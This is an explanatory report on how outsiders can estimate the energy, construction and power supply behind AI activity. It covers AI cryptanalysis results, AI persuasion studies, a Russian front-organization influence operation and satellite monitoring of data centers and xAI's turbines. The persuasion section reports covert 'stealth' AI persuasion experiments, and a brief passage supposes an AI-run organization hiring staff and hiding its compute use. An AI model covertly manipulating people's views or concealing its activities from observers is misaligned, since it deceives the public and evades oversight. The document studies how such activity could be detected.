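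Cryptographers had estimated that breaking the smallest version of HAWK would take 2⁶⁴ steps. The attack cut this to 2³⁸, about 67 million times fewer. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), an assessment on a cryptography blog, confirms that the code runs and breaks a deliberately weakened version in a few hours. It also stresses that the attack extended well-known tools and needed no fundamentally new mathematics.

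Anthropic did not publish the electricity use, but the cost sets a rough ceiling on it. If the whole $100,000 had gone on renting H100 chips at $2 an hour each, and each chip, with its share of servers and cooling, drew 2.03 kW (1.45 kW of IT power at a PUE of 1.4), the total would have been roughly 100 MWh.

$100,000 ÷ $2 per chip-hour = 50,000 chip-hours

50,000 chip-hours ÷ 60 hours ≈ 830 chips

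830 chips × 2.03 kW ≈ 1.7 MW

The true figure is probably much lower, because Anthropic's prices also have to cover staff, training and profit. It would be higher only if the company sold the work below cost or paid much less for its chips. At $1 per chip-hour, the ceiling doubles to 3.4 MW. At the rate from Couch's coding agents, about 75 Wh per dollar, the work would use only 7.5 megawatt-hours (MWh), or 125 kW on average.

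In a second result from the same announcement, Mythos Preview improved an attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, and wrote about a billion tokens in roughly a week. At Couch's rate for output, those tokens would take about 2 MWh, or an average of 12 kW over the week, not counting the text the model read. Mythos Preview may well need more energy per token than the models Couch studied, but even ten times as much would be a small load for a data center.

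Even the ceiling of 1.7 MW would be less than 2% of a 100 MW data center's power, far too little to stand out from the other customers' work.

Two computing records set in September 2026 kept physical machines busy but needed no new site either. RSA is an encryption method that is secure only as long as nobody can factor a very large number, and researchers test its strength on a public list of such numbers. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the help of Cognition's Devin agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic then factored an 896-bit number with Claude. The previous record, 829 bits, had stood since 2020. The agents adapted existing free software to run on graphics chips, and both projects used machines that would otherwise have been idle. The buildings may have warmed slightly, but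 on a thermal camera that would look like a week of heavier use by ordinary customers.

The public knows about all these results because the people behind them published them. Anthropic sent the HAWK attack to a public mailing list of the US standards agency, NIST, with code that others could run, and anyone can check a factored number by multiplying the factors. The AES result was harder to confirm, and two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in what the model had found in a week. An organization that wanted to use such an attack rather than publish it would have no reason to leave the code or the proof where others could find it.

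### What persuasion achieves and what it consumes

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested AI systems against people in 18,978 text conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person than a neutral chat, and the AI raised 21.3 pence more.

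The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply and began almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Among people the researchers reached again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

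Participants in that study had agreed to the conversation, which people outside a study may not do. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) gave some of its 3,160 participants a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy only when the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. That figure comes from a yes-or-no question, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0-to-100 scale. The result suggests that the hard part is getting people to sit through an argument. It also supports *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), which argues that the strong effects in studies have not carried over to the real world. Campaigns in private chats would be hard to detect, though, so the lack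 of known cases is weaker evidence than the experiment.

Whatever its effect, a conversation takes very little computing. At 294 words per reply and a typical six exchanges, an AI system writes about 1,760 words, or 2,350 tokens. It also rereads the conversation at each turn, which adds up to about 10,000 tokens if its instructions are 500 tokens long and the other person writes about 30 words at a time. With Couch's rates and no caching:

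10,000 × 390 Wh per million + 2,350 × 1,950 Wh per million ≈ 8.5 Wh

Each conversation with the AI is estimated to use about as much energy as a two-kilowatt room heater does in 15 seconds. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, so the average power is about 36 watts, roughly a third of the body heat of the canvasser the AI would replace. A million such conversations in a month would draw 12 kW on average. If the estimate is ten times too low, the campaign would need only 120 kW, about 1% of the power of a 10 MW site.

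### The front organization in Latin America

An influence operation can also employ people, which gives it a physical side. OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* on October 8, 2026, that it had banned accounts behind a Russian operation it called Dark Clark. People ran this operation and used AI mostly to help with paperwork, so it was not an AI-run organization. But an AI-run one could hire staff in much the same way, as the café in Stockholm did.

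The operators controlled a research group in Latin America, the Social Research Center, through an invented director, "Mia Clark". Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the center claimed to provide research on the Indian diaspora in the region. Its local employees did genuine research and apparently did not know who they were working for. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network*, adds that the operators paid them salaries and that the center published more than 60 articles. Accounts of the operation mention staff but no office, and the researchers may have worked from home. If there was an office, it would have looked like any other from above.

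The operators exposed themselves by using ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. These reports discussed wage scales, hiring and firing, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*. OpenAI inferred that the operators were running the center rather than working for it or watching it. The content of their accounts therefore mattered more than the location of their computers, which they had disguised with virtual private networks.

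The reports were useful evidence of control but poor evidence of success. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Investigators had to check each claim against sources outside the chat logs. For example, the operators wrote that they had posed as education officials in Lima and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) found a Peruvian news report that one such event had taken place, and a Polish report on it drew a response from a member of the European Parliament. Although the event was physical, an overhead camera would have shown only a school day.

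OpenAI rated the operation 5 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads, the highest rating it had given any campaign it had disrupted. An Iranian campaign in the same announcement was rated 4. It placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets under the names of seven invented journalists, apparently without a front office or local researchers.

### Large effects, small footprints and the records that remain

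| Activity | Effect | Footprint of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Microwave trading links | Prices reach New Jersey at least 1.85 ms sooner | Chains of towers over about 1,180 km |
| XTX Markets' research | Better trading algorithms, by an unpublished amount | A campus whose first building has 22.5 MW of IT power |
| Attack on HAWK | 67 million times less work to break its smallest version | None, with at most about 1.7 MW for 60 hours in shared data centers |
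| One persuasive conversation | About 13 points at first, about 2 after several months | None, with about 8.5 Wh in a shared data center |
| Dark Clark | Reached 5 on a six-point scale | A few employees and perhaps an office |

The size of an operation's effect is only loosely related to its physical footprint. Firms built the towers because the last two milliseconds were worth money to them, whereas the HAWK attack depended on an idea. The relationship is stronger at larger scales, since a thousand projects like the HAWK attack running at once could draw up to 1.7 gigawatts. Nobody could hide the data centers, but the operators could still hide what they were using them for.

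Other companies' records capture the work itself. An exchange logs every order with its time, its price and the member firm that sent it. The price data it sells to the public omit the names, so a researcher can measure how fast the market reacts but must ask the exchange or its regulator who traded. Firms often trade through brokers, so identifying them may also require the broker's files.

Code repositories, the shared archives where programmers store their work, record each change with its date and the account that made it. Anyone can follow the history of a public project and run its code. But most companies keep their repositories private, and an account name doesn't show whether a person or an agent made the change. An organization can also rewrite the history of a repository it controls, which it can't do with an exchange's order log.

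AI companies and social networks also keep records of their users' accounts. OpenAI could read the Russian operators' reports because the operators had written them on its system. Payments can also lead investigators to such accounts. Lautman writes that in July 2026 investigators found invoices for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions at Politology, a Russian influence network, but did not establish a link to Dark Clark. If an influence operation ran a free model on its own server, investigators would have to start from the messages people received.

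## Construction: data centers in Ajman and Horinger

Satellites can't see a chatbot's conversations, but they can see the data center it runs in being built. Over a year or more, bare ground turns into foundations, a steel frame and a roof, and free satellite images can record the change. In Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, an analyst compared such images with a builder's progress reports and found that one report was probably wrong. In Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, images are the main evidence for how much AI computing one of China's largest sites contains.

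### Ajman's schedule and its images

Khazna Data Centers, an Abu Dhabi company, announced the Ajman project in October 2024. Cabral (2024) reports in *Abu Dhabi's Khazna unveils UAE's largest data centre* that the company then had 360 MW of capacity and that Ajman, at 100 MW, would be its biggest site in the country. The announcement published by the UAE Government describes 20 data halls of 5 MW each on 100,000 square meters, or about 1,000 pixels in a free Sentinel-2 image. Foreign interest in such sites grew in November 2025, when the US Commerce Department decided to allow sales of advanced chips to the UAE.

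The Federation of American Scientists compared images of the site with what Khazna was announcing at the time.

| Date of image | What it shows | Khazna's announcements |
|---|---|---|
| May 3, 2024 | Two fenced construction yards and white storage units | None yet |
| October 14, 2024 | A marked-out perimeter with a dark line inside it | Ground broken (mid-October) |
| November 16, 2024 | The dark line is the start of a paved road | |
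| April 3, 2025 | Incomplete foundations, with bare ground to the east | Steel structures complete (April 21) |
| May 28 and June 10, 2025 | Pale material, probably concrete slabs, over a dark base layer | |
| August 22, 2025 | A metal frame nearing completion, with the eastern end still exposed | |
| November 13, 2025 | A roof well under way | |

The first image was taken five months before the announcement, but it would not have revealed the project. It shows two fenced yards near a power station and a housing development, and the yards could have been the start of almost anything.

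The claim that the project had broken ground was accurate. The phrase is loose but usually means the first digging, and the free October image shows disturbed soil inside the perimeter. Only a sharper Google Earth image from a month later showed that the dark line was a road.

The claim about the steel is much harder to reconcile with the images. Gulf Construction printed Khazna's wording, "With the steel structures now complete", and MEED's *Khazna breaks ground on new UAE data centre projects* reported the same thing. The Federation of American Scientists concludes from the April 3 image that the steel could not have been finished, because the foundations weren't. That image was taken 18 days before the press release, which leaves a small chance that the work was finished in between. The images from May and June are better evidence because they still show foundation work more than a month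 after the release.

Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", as the Federation of American Scientists acknowledges. The steel might have been ready in a factory but not yet put up, for example, or the company might have been describing only the first few halls. Either reading could make the statement true, but a customer who took it to mean a finished frame would have thought the project at least four months further along than it was. The images can't show what the company meant or whether anyone intended to mislead.

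Khazna's opening date moved too. The company originally said the data center would be completed within 15 months and operating by the third quarter of 2025. Fifteen months from the announcement would be January 2026, so the two targets agree only if Khazna was counting from about June 2024, soon after the fenced yards appeared. Either schedule was ambitious, because most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning.

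Khazna gave December 2026 as the date for an "initial project phase" in the same April 2025 release as the steel claim. S&P Global (2025) reported in October that the site should open by the second half of 2026. BriefGlance's *Khazna's 100MW Liquid-Cooled AI Data Hub Sets New Standard in the UAE* (2026), a February article about a reliability certificate the project had just received, repeated the December date. The certificate covers the design documents, so it is not evidence of how much has been built.

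An outsider who saw the unfinished foundations in an April 2025 image could have ruled out an opening that summer. But Khazna itself abandoned the date within three weeks, so the images mainly confirmed the delay rather than revealing it. Someone relying on free archives might not have had the April image in time, because providers make older images easier to get than new ones.

### Eight stages

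From cases like this one, the Federation of American Scientists derives eight stages that an analyst can use to judge how far along a project is:

1. Site clearing
2. Data hall planning
3. Foundation work
4. Steel framing
5. Roofing
6. Cladding
7. Ventilation, substations and cooling
8. Commissioning

Ajman had reached the fifth stage by November 2025. The stages can overlap on a large building. In August, the frame was nearly complete in parts of the hall while the slab was still exposed at the eastern end.

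Photographs of the foundations may also show marks on the floor where the rows of server racks will stand, which would help an analyst estimate the site's capacity. The roof later hides the floor, so after that the analyst has to use archived images.

Commissioning is the hardest stage to recognize from above because it consists mostly of installing and testing equipment indoors, and the outside of the building may hardly change. At Horinger, Epoch AI had to look for indirect signs that commissioning had ended.

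### Three zones at Horinger

Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has a data center campus in Horinger, near the city of Hohhot. Satellite images show that villages once stood on the site. The campus has three zones: West, South and North. The table follows the timeline in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which is based on seven high-resolution images, Huawei's disclosures and estimates of chip supply.

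| Date | What happened or was visible | IT power in operation |
|---|---|---|
| October 8, 2023 | Land clearing begins in all three zones after an official ceremony | 0 |
| February 24, 2025 | Building 1 structurally complete; Building 4 lacks several cooling towers; shells of Buildings 2 and 5 under construction | 0 |
| June 11, 2025 | Fans turning on Building 1 | 42 MW |
| March 5, 2026 | Water vapor over Building 1; a crane over Building 4 | 42 MW |
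| May 12, 2026 | Fans turning on Building 4, and cars parked in front | 87 MW |
| August 18, 2026 | Fans turning on Building 5 | 170 MW |

The megawatt figures are based on Epoch AI's cooling model. The analysts also left out the North zone because of its cooling equipment. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes nearly identical three-story buildings in each zone, but one in the North zone had only three cooling towers and a few small chillers on its roof, and another had no visible cooling. Nothing was added for at least six months. Modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average, so buildings with so little cooling are unlikely to hold many of them.

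Images alone would not have shown that the other two zones were for AI. Huawei's documents mention servers designed mainly for training and running large models, although the campus probably has other uses.

### How the analysts decided that a building was running

Epoch AI first checked that a building looked finished, with its cooling, backup generators and parking lot in place and no sign of further construction. It then looked for movement or heat.

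Spinning fans were the most useful sign that a building had started up. Satellite cameras often record different colors a split second apart, so a spinning fan blade appears in a different position in each color, which leaves a colored "ghost" around the fan. These ghosts were the main evidence that Buildings 1, 4 and 5 were running.

The second sign was water vapor. An evaporative cooling tower gives off moist air, which can condense into a visible plume in cold weather. In March 2026 Epoch AI saw vapor over Building 1 but none over Building 4. A missing plume doesn't usually show that a tower is off, because a tower can run without one on a warm or dry day, but the vapor over Building 1 means the weather was probably cold enough for a plume. There was also still a crane over Building 4, so the analysts judged that the building was not yet operating at full capacity. By May the fans were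 turning and cars were parked between the building and its generators. The cars are weak evidence that the building was operating, since they could have belonged to people who were still installing servers.

None of these signs shows how much work a building is doing. Technicians testing an empty building would also turn on the fans, and a plume only shows that a tower is getting rid of some heat. Thermal images would be a more direct test. The dates are also uncertain, because they record when images were taken. Building 1 was complete in an image from February 24, 2025, and its fans were turning in one from June 11, so it could have started at any time in the three and a half months between.

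Building 4 also shows that a finished shell can be misleading. It was structurally complete except for some cooling towers in February 2025, and landscapers had mostly finished the grounds by June, but the first evidence that it was running came 11 months after that. An outsider who assumed it was running once the landscaping was done would have credited Huawei with 45 MW nearly a year too early.

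### Filling the racks on paper

The cooling equipment shows how much computing a building could support, but Huawei might not have filled the building. Cottier and Bye estimate that the four buildings in the West and South zones that look complete have enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power. To estimate how much is installed, Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area, the development zone around the campus.

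286 MW × 0.76 ≈ 217 MW

This nearly matches the 216 MW that Epoch AI expects once the fourth building opens. Working backward from the 170 MW now in operation gives the three running buildings a capacity of about 224 MW. If only half their racks were full, the true figure would be 112 MW instead of 170 MW, but the roofs would look the same in images. The 76% is an average that includes other companies' buildings, and Huawei's could easily be fuller or emptier.

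Better data on occupancy would be useful well beyond Horinger. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 GW of data center capacity in China and notes that published estimates differ by a factor of 15. The paper calls it lazy to assume, as many do, that much of this capacity is empty.

Epoch AI also made assumptions about the chips inside. It took its estimates of Huawei's chip sales over time, allowed four months between sale and installation, and assumed that each building got whatever was available. On that basis, the three running buildings contain about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. One 910C has about 0.76 times the computing capacity of an H100, so the site's total comes to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

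Cottier and Bye checked that Huawei had made enough chips for the estimate to be possible. Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, and Horinger would need about 11% of them. The estimate is therefore plausible, but this check is not an independent test because the same sales figures went into the estimate.

Epoch AI has revised its estimates for the site once, according to its *AI data centers updates*. On November 6, 2026, it lowered the estimate for power from 184 to 170 MW and the estimate for computing from 89,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents. It also raised its 2028 forecast for power slightly and cut its 2028 forecast for computing by 16%. The changes are small compared with the confidence interval, and they are a good reason not to read much into the last digit of these estimates.

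### Horinger and Colossus 2

Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Memphis, Tennessee, is the world's largest AI data center. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives it 946 MW of IT power and 1.112 million H100-equivalents as of June 2026. Horinger therefore has 18% of the power of Colossus 2 but only about 7% of its computing. The difference comes from the chips:

Horinger: 170 MW ÷ 81,000 ≈ 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent

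Colossus 2: 946 MW ÷ 1,112,000 ≈ 0.85 kW per H100-equivalent

By these estimates, Huawei needs about two and a half times as much power for the same computing capacity. Comparing the two sites by cooling equipment alone would therefore make Horinger look much closer to Colossus 2 than it is. Even the top of Epoch AI's confidence interval for Horinger, 141,000 H100-equivalents, would be only 13% of the capacity in Memphis, so the conclusion that Horinger is far behind holds even if the occupancy estimate is wrong.

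The evidence for Colossus 2 is also stronger than the evidence for Horinger, where Epoch AI had to infer the chip numbers. SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing reports about 110,000 processors and 210 MW for the first cluster, and images from September 2025 show 121 chillers that could support 200 MW. The two power figures are close, and they come from sources with different weaknesses.

The cost comparison is less reliable. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger cost $6.4 billion and Colossus 2 $35.8 billion, and both figures work out to about $38 billion per gigawatt. That is Epoch AI's general rate, so the Horinger figure probably does not reflect Chinese prices. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) reports that another campus in the region delivered its first phase at a fifth of US costs.

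After a broad search of China's main data center regions, Cottier and Bye found two sites, VNET's in Ulanqab and Huawei's in Wuhu, that are probably as large as Horinger or slightly larger.

### How fast the sites go up

| Site | Starting point | First computing | Largest capacity so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | Land clearing, October 2023 | 42 MW after 20 months | 170 MW after 34 months |
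| Colossus 2 | Land clearing beside an existing building, February 2025 | 239 MW after 8 months | 946 MW after 15 months |
| Galaxy, Ulanqab | Not dated | 120 MW within a year | 120 MW delivered, 800 MW planned |
| Khazna Ajman | Groundbreaking, October 2024 | Planned after 26 months | None confirmed |

Colossus 2 had a head start because the site already had a building. Galaxy, the campus that Tan and colleagues visited, had plenty of labor nearby. According to a local report, nearly 30,000 construction workers were on 22 data center projects in the surrounding zone.

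Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power at the sites it then tracked. The one-year figure was a projection for Colossus 2, which was expected to pass 1 GW in February 2026. If facility power was 1.3 times IT power, the ratio the announcement treats as typical, the site had only about 640 MW of facility power in early April and about 1,230 MW in mid-June. It must have passed 1 GW between those dates, roughly two to four months late. The projection's error was small for a site growing this fast, and much smaller than Khazna's.

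Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At those rates, power grows 2.3-fold each year and computing 3.3-fold, which implies that the record sites get about 40% more computing from each megawatt every year as newer chips replace older ones. Buildings and cooling equipment are therefore growing quickly, but more slowly than the computing inside them.

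At that pace, the record for power would quadruple in the 20 months Horinger took to start its first building, so a site can lose its rank before it opens.

### Farmland, desert and forest

In September 2026, The Washington Post published satellite images showing how this growth has changed land in the United States. CBS News reports in *Data centers are changing America's landscape, report says* that hundreds of very large data centers are being built on former farmland, shrubland, desert and forest, and that thousands more are coming. The research company Cleanview has counted more than 1,300 data centers already operating in the country.

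Converted land is easy to measure, because a cleared field contrasts with its surroundings and free image archives go back years, but it is a poor guide to how much computing a site holds. Huawei began clearing all three zones at Horinger at the same time, yet the buildings in one of them probably contain few AI chips. At Colossus 2, part of the computing went into an existing building, so a map of newly cleared land would miss that part.

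### How much warning construction gives

At Horinger, the shell of Building 5 was visible in February 2025, and the building was running by August 2026, so a watcher would have had about 18 months' notice of another 83 MW. At Colossus 2, less than eight months passed between the first clearing and the first 239 MW. If a company fits out an existing warehouse, a watcher might get almost no notice.

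Even after a building has been spotted, its opening date has to be estimated. Epoch AI expects Building 2 at Horinger to start around December 22, 2026, based on a local government notice about a completion filing in September plus three months for installing servers. For Building 6, which was under construction in August 2026, it averaged the construction times from two earlier cases. Huawei's previous buildings at Horinger took about two years from the start of the shell to nearly full operation, and a similar building in Wuhu took an estimated 550 days. The average puts the opening in February 2028, but Building 4's long wait for its cooling towers suggests that the date could slip by many months. A report that the campus might grow to 50 buildings is unconfirmed, and there is no construction on that scale so far.

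Regular images can at least show when construction is falling behind schedule, and a builder who knows that outsiders are checking has a reason to announce dates more carefully. The images become much less informative once a building opens.

A data center's users can change without any construction. At Colossus 2, Anthropic and the software company Cursor use chips that belong to SpaceX's AI business. Anthropic began using them in June 2026, and outsiders know this from an announcement.

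## Electricity: the xAI site in Memphis

A data center needs electricity constantly, even after it stops growing, and much of the equipment that supplies it is outdoors. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began building a data center called Colossus 1 in South Memphis in the spring of 2024. (SpaceX acquired xAI in 2026.) The site is a useful test case because outsiders can check what they infer from images against the local utility's published figure for how much power it agreed to supply.

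### Substations, turbines and generators from above

A substation lowers the voltage of power from transmission lines and distributes it to the buildings. The Federation of American Scientists describes a typical one as a flat, gray, rectangular lot with box-shaped transformers and thin steel frames that can cast sharp shadows. A similar lot without transformers is probably a switchyard, which only routes power. In hot, dry countries such as the UAE, the substation may be inside a building, and cables can run underground anywhere. An analyst who sees no substation therefore can't conclude that a site uses little power.

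The exhaust stacks of gas turbines look like circles from overhead, and the turbines usually stand in rows facing the same way. Backup generators, which are often diesel, are smaller and look like long, pale containers lined up near the data hall. Unlike cooling equipment, they have no visible fans. Many sites have no turbines because they buy all their power from distant plants.

### Three substations

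An image of Colossus 1 from October 19, 2025, shows three substations. The utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), had marked two of the locations on a Google Earth picture in July 2024. It listed the northeastern substation at 8 MW and a future one to the northwest at 150 MW. The third, to the southeast, is about the same size as the northwestern one, so the Federation of American Scientists inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW.

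MLGW's own figures, from May 2025, differ slightly. xAI was then receiving 8 MW through the old substation and 142 MW through the new one, and had asked for another 150 MW through a substation still under construction.

Inferred from the image: 8 + 150 + 150 = 308 MW

Stated by the utility: 8 + 142 + 150 = 300 MW

The error is less than 3%, but this was an easy test. The image showed only the relative size of two lots, and the utility provided the megawatts for one of them. MLGW had also announced the third substation's 150 MW five months before the image was taken. Without a nearby substation of known capacity, an analyst would have had to estimate capacity from area alone, and area also depends on the voltage, the layout and the room left for expansion.

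The images are better evidence of construction progress than of power delivery. MLGW expected to deliver the extra power in the fall of 2025. By February 11, 2026, the third substation looked complete to Epoch AI, with red cables connected to the building, but the cables don't show when the power came on.

### Four figures close to 300 MW

| Figure | What it measures | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 200–500 MW | Power of the whole facility | Epoch AI's cooling model |
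| 300 MW | Grid power for the whole facility | MLGW's announcement |
| More than 300 MW | Probably IT power | Anthropic's announcement |
| 340 MW | IT power | Epoch AI's later estimate |

The Federation of American Scientists notes that the range from the cooling model is consistent with the published 300 MW. This agreement is weak support for the model because the top of the range is two and a half times the bottom, so even a fairly poor estimate would have fallen inside it.

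The other three figures are similar but don't all measure the same thing. MLGW's 300 MW has to power the cooling and lights as well as the chips. Anthropic, which agreed in May 2026 to rent the site, described it as more than 300 MW, which Epoch AI takes to mean the computing equipment alone. At a peak PUE between 1.2 and 1.4, Epoch AI's estimate of 340 MW of IT power would require 408 to 476 MW for the whole facility, well over the 300 MW MLGW had agreed to supply. Epoch AI's estimate may be too high, the utility may have increased the supply since, or the site could get the rest from its own gas turbines.

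### Thirty-five turbines in Memphis

xAI installed turbines at Colossus 1 before the utility could deliver enough power. They became a public issue in the spring of 2025, when the Southern Environmental Law Center, a group opposed to the turbines, obtained pictures from a small plane. An aerial photograph from March 31 shows rows of them, and by April observers had counted 35. The flight also carried a photographer with a handheld thermal camera, and the group's thermal images showed that more than 30 were running.

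Sources disagree about what xAI was allowed to do at the time. The Federation of American Scientists writes that xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024 and that 35 was a clear violation. *'A different set of rules'*, Evan Simon's investigation for the nonprofit newsroom Floodlight, reports that county officials maintained that the turbines needed no permit, and that the county first permitted 15 in July 2025. If Floodlight's account is right, xAI had no limit of 15 to exceed that spring, and the question is whether it could legally run any turbines without a permit.

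xAI's defense was that the turbines were temporary, according to Owen (2026), in *xAI Got Permits for 15 Turbines and Ran 35*, a summary of a CNBC film. The Southern Environmental Law Center argued that they broke the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had long held that such machines need permits, but it leaves the permits themselves to state and local agencies, and the county disagreed with its reading.

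xAI began removing turbines after the complaints. The satellite image from October 2025 shows 12, and the Federation of American Scientists concludes that xAI was keeping to its permit. The count does show that xAI had no more than 15 turbines in view that day. It doesn't show how much they ran or what they emitted, and it covers only one site.

### Twenty-seven more in Mississippi

By then xAI was also powering Colossus 2, its larger data center nearby, from a 114-acre site just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Public records that Floodlight obtained show turbines had been running there since at least November 2025. An outsider who checked only the Memphis site would have seen the number of turbines fall by two-thirds while the company was assembling a larger fleet a few miles away.

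A fence and a line of trees hide most of the Southaven plant from the road. Simon explains in an interview with Gillies, in *Inside the reporting*, how he photographed it in late January 2026. He first tried to fly a rented thermal drone from a nearby park, but the height limit in that airspace kept it below the treetops. A resident across the street then let him take off from her backyard. The images show several exhaust stacks glowing with heat. Simon asked three experts, including a former head of air enforcement at the EPA, to examine them, and reported that at least 15 turbines were running. Emails between xAI's consultants and state regulators confirmed that 27 were on the site, none with an air permit.

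Mississippi's regulators did not dispute that the turbines were running. They said the turbines were mobile because they sat on trailers, and that state law temporarily exempted them from permits. Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* gives the exemption period as up to a year. The EPA had reaffirmed its opposite view on January 15, warning that an exemption could leave such engines with no emission standards. The state replied that the EPA's rule left the decision to the state. Former EPA enforcement chief Bruce Buckheit called the operation illegal.

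xAI then applied in January for a permit to run 41 turbines at Southaven, and the state approved an expansion of the plant, according to Floodlight's *Data Centers* page. In April the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued over what it called an unpermitted power plant. The US Justice Department moved in June to join the case on xAI's side and asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that a shutdown would threaten AI innovation and national security. A Pentagon official told the court that xAI's Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work.

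The number of turbines also kept growing. In July, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that regulators' emails showed 59 installed. Gaffney puts the number at 69 for the same month, with a total capacity of about 1,775 MW. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines* describes a further addition, which works on the same principle as the other turbines. Pictures and records have largely established how many turbines there were, but a court will have to decide whether a turbine on a trailer needs a permit.

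### Turbines present and turbines running

| Date | Site | Turbines present | Turbines running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Colossus 1 | 35 (aerial photographs) | More than 30 (thermal images from a plane) |
| October 2025 | Colossus 1 | 12 visible (satellite image) | Unknown |
| Late January 2026 | Colossus 1 | 15 permitted | Some (thermal drone) |
| Late January 2026 | Southaven | 27 (drone images and emails) | At least 15 (thermal drone) |
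| July 2026 | Southaven | 59 to 69 (state records) | Unknown |

An ordinary photograph can show that a turbine is present but usually not that it is burning gas. The 27 turbines at Southaven could have been spares or not yet connected. The thermal images showed that 15 of them were burning gas when Simon took the pictures. The records cover a longer period and show that 18 had been used since November, so the two counts are consistent.

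The difference matters for estimating power. Gaffney's July figures imply an average of about 26 MW per turbine:

1,775 MW ÷ 69 turbines ≈ 26 MW

15 running × 26 MW ≈ 390 MW

27 present × 26 MW ≈ 700 MW

Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 2 imply that the whole facility could draw about 310 MW in October 2025 and 640 MW in early April 2026. The estimate of 390 MW for late January falls between the two. Counting every turbine would have given a figure higher than the site could use even in April. This is only a rough check, because the January turbines may have been smaller than the later ones, and a hot stack doesn't show whether its turbine is running at full or half power.

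Fleets like this one may become common. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 GW of gas capacity that companies plan to build specifically for US data centers. Developers often announce more than they build, but even a fraction of that capacity would add many more turbines that satellites could see.

### Four hundred data centers

Few sites have had as much attention as the two in Memphis. In November 2026, a Harvard-led team published a nationwide count of hyperscale data centers in *Nature Sustainability*. These are the largest data centers, and they run cloud services and AI. Dominici (2026), one of the study's researchers, explains in *The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI* that the United States has no authoritative public list of them, so the team had to make its own.

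*Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, a preprint of the study by Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), starts with 675 sites from Baxtel, a company that sells data about the industry. The researchers matched each address to a rooftop and then to a building outline on a public map, and checked satellite and aerial images for large, uniform buildings and electrical equipment. They confirmed and measured 403 sites. Baxtel had power capacities for 397 of these, and the researchers estimated the other six with a statistical model based on floor area, climate and grid region.

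None of this showed how much electricity the buildings were using. The researchers therefore multiplied each site's capacity by the 8,760 hours in a year and by a load factor, the average share of its capacity that a site draws. The average capacity was 39.9 MW, so their central estimate works out as follows:

403 sites × 39.9 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.58 ≈ 82 million MWh, or 82 terawatt-hours (TWh)

| Load factor | Assumption behind it | Total for the year |
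|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | Ordinary servers, in a building sized for their rated maximum power | 68 TWh |
| 0.58 | Ordinary servers, in a building sized for their measured maximum | 82 TWh |
| 0.663 | Average power use of the servers, applied to the whole building | 93 TWh |
| 0.70 | A large share of AI training | 99 TWh |

The third factor comes from an earlier estimate that hyperscale servers run at full power for 48.8% of the time and draw 34.2% of full power for the rest:

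0.488 × 1 + 0.512 × 0.342 = 0.663

Guidi and colleagues think this is probably too high for a whole building. Builders size the electrical equipment for the hottest days, add a safety margin and leave room for more servers, so even a busy site rarely uses its full capacity. As a check, the researchers calculated a load factor from cooling efficiency in different climates and got about 0.59, close to their central assumption.

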